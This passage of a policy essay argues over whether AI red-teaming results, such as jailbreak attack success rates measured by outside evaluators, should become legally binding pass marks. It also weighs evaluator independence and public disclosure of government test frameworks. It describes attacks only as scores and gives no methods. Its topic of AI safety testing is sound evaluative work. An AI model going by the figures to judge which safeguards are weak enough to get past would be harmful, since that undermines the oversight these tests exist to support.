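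Publishing the scores might be enough without a rule. American crash ratings never had a pass mark, and carmakers improved their cars anyway. But customers are likely to put less pressure on AI developers than they did on carmakers, because a chatbot that refuses to help terrorists mostly protects strangers, not the buyer and their family as a safer car does. Large companies and governments may care more, because they worry about their reputations and can write test results into contracts.

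### The case that binding protocols are premature

Sceptics can point out that the science of testing is still unsettled. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid many questions about the field's methods and independence. The government institutes left red teaming out of their first best-practice document. Attack success rates can also differ for reasons unrelated to the models, so a law based on them could punish the wrong company.

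The best reply is that a minimum standard doesn't need precise measurements. FAR.AI's judge missed far more successful attacks than it falsely reported, so its errors can hardly explain why Grok 4.5 failed. Crash ratings were also better at identifying the worst cars than at ranking decent ones. But this supports only a low pass mark. If a regulator demanded that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, differences between judges could easily decide which models passed.

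Doubts about independence are harder to answer. A binding test would make a favourable result more valuable, and the laboratories that certified cladding showed how a tester can come to depend on its customers. Under the EU's Code, developers normally find their own outside evaluators. The Commission could reduce this conflict of interest by appointing and paying evaluators itself, as the Act allows, but it would need enough qualified people.

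Another objection is that a test required by law would stay the same while attackers invent new methods within weeks. Developers would also have a strong reason to fix only what the law mentioned. FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as attacks and defences change, and Gray Swan can add attacks from each new competition. A law could require developers to meet the latest version of a standard. But a private organization could then change companies' legal duties without a vote, so a public body would probably have to approve each revision. Approval would take time and give companies a chance to lobby for an easier test.

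People who disagree about binding tests can still agree that the rules should be public. Semafor reported in September 2026 that more than two dozen groups from the left and right had urged the White House to release its framework. In a letter organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government. The administration replied to Protect Democracy that disclosure could gravely damage national security.

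There is good reason to hide the tasks in a test of hacking ability, since attackers and developers could both exploit them, but less reason to hide everything else. Gray Swan keeps its test items private but publishes what it measures and how each model scored. The government could do the same by disclosing which kinds of model it reviews, who conducts the tests and what happens after a bad result. Mondaq expects that participation may become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that declined could attract suspicion. Smaller developers might then have to prepare for a review whose terms only their largest competitors had seen.
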